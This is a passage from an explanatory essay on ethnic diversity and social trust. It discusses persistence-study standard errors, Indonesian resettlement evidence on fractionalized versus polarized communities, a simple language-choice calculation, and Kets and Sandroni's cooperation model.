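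A statistical objection to studies like this is also that nearby places tend to be alike in many ways, so two maps can match by coincidence. Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, included the slave trade's effect on trust among the claims in this line of research. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, proposed replacing the historical data with artificial noise that varies across the map in a similar way. If the noise often predicts the modern outcome just as well, the original result means little. Nunn and Wantchekon allowed for similarities between places less than five degrees apart, and their margins of error hardly changed. But this adjustment may not be enough if the similarities extend across much larger regions.

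### Many small groups or a few large ones

In the 1980s, the Indonesian government moved two million migrants to hundreds of new settlements, where people of various ethnicities started communities together. *Unity in Diversity?* (Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues, 2019) examined whether residents spoke the national language at home, whom they married and what they named their children.

Communities with many small groups became more integrated by these measures. In communities with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own ethnicity and integration declined. Social capital, public goods and ethnic conflict followed similar patterns. Both effects were weaker where groups lived apart within a community, which suggests that everyday contact mattered.

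Researchers call the first kind of community fractionalized and the second polarized. To calculate a common polarization index, they square each group's share of the population, multiply the result by the share of people outside that group, add up the products and multiply the total by 4. A community with two equal groups gets the maximum score of 1, while one with ten equal groups gets only 0.36, although it scores higher on the fractionalization index.

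Group size changes what people gain by integrating. Suppose children who grow up speaking their group's language gain 1 from dealing with a member of the group and 0.2 from dealing with an outsider, while those who grow up speaking the national language gain 0.55 from dealing with anyone. In a village with two equal groups, the group's language brings an average of 0.6, which is more than 0.55, so parents keep it. With ten equal groups it brings only 0.28, so they switch. Parents in this example can predict how everyone will behave, and they need not feel differently about outsiders to make the switch.

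Intermarriage is a less telling sign of a change in identity than language or children's names, because it depends partly on the number and sizes of the groups in a village. If people chose spouses at random, half of marriages would be mixed in a village with two equal groups, and 90 percent would be mixed in a village with ten equal groups.

Kets and Sandroni's model can produce a similar pattern for cooperation, but only at some levels of initial trust. It has just two groups, but the same calculation works for ten equal groups if every pair of groups is as closely connected as the original two. In the milder version of the repeated game, where an exploited partner gets 0, these percentages of pairs cooperate:

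| Initial trust | Homogeneous | Two equal groups | Ten equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 49 | 43 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 57 | 52 | 100 |

With ten groups, people get little guidance from their impulses, because nine in ten potential partners are outsiders. When trust is low, no one cooperates as a result. When trust is 0.7, even people with an impulse to defect expect enough others to cooperate, so everyone cooperates. The Indonesian results could therefore fit the model if the settlers began with fairly high trust. They also fit the simpler explanation that small groups have more to gain from a common language, and the outcomes that Bazzi and colleagues measured don't distinguish between the two explanations.

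The results cast doubt on any single forecast for all diverse societies. Putnam's optimism fits the communities with many small groups, but those with a few large groups moved further away from the broad identities he expected. A forecast based only on the fractionalization index would get this backward, because the communities that integrated better score as more diverse.

### Warmer feelings or better predictions?

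Putnam recommended building community centers and athletic fields where immigrants and natives can meet, and making English lessons easier to get. Meeting could make people like outsiders more, or it could teach them what outsiders are likely to do, but only the second would reduce strategic uncertainty.

Surveys rarely distinguish between these effects. *Are diverse societies less cohesive?* found that ethnic diversity was associated with more trust in people in general, through contact between groups and how threatened people felt. Feeling threatened is closer to an attitude than to a prediction about what someone will do in a particular situation. It is also unclear whether contact came before trust, since trusting people may seek out more contact.

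The Norwegian army recruits who shared rooms with members of minorities provide better evidence that contact can raise trust. But their choices in the trust games could reflect affection as well as expectations. To separate the two, researchers could add two tasks before and after the contact. In one, participants would earn money for accurately predicting what outsiders will do. In the other, they would share money with an outsider who has no decision to make, as players did in Kampala. If contact only makes outsiders easier to predict, the predictions should improve but the gifts shouldn't change.

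More accurate predictions of how outsiders will behave don't always raise trust. People who expect half of outsiders to cooperate will become more trusting if they learn that the true share is 80 percent, and less trusting if it is 20 percent. Warmer feelings toward outsiders would make them more generous in both cases.

For trust to rise across a town, people must also apply what they learn from the outsiders they meet to those they haven't met. Someone who comes to trust 20 members of another group, in a town with 2,000 of them, may still be unsure about the other 1,980.

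Language lessons act more directly on expectations, because they help people tell each other what they plan to do. When Boczoń and colleagues allowed groups of four to chat, first-round cooperation rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. A local rule can also help. If everyone in a flood-prone neighborhood knows that residents clear the drains on the first Saturday of the month, both groups know when to turn up and whom to expect, even if they don't like each other any more than before. The benefit might be limited to clearing drains, or it might spread if people carry habits from one activity to another, as they do in Bednar and Page's model.

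In Kets and Sandroni's model, however, a society with two cultural groups can cooperate more than a homogeneous one where initial trust is high. Making the groups culturally identical could then reduce cooperation. Raising initial trust never reduces cooperation in their numerical example, so it is the safer aim where trust is already high.
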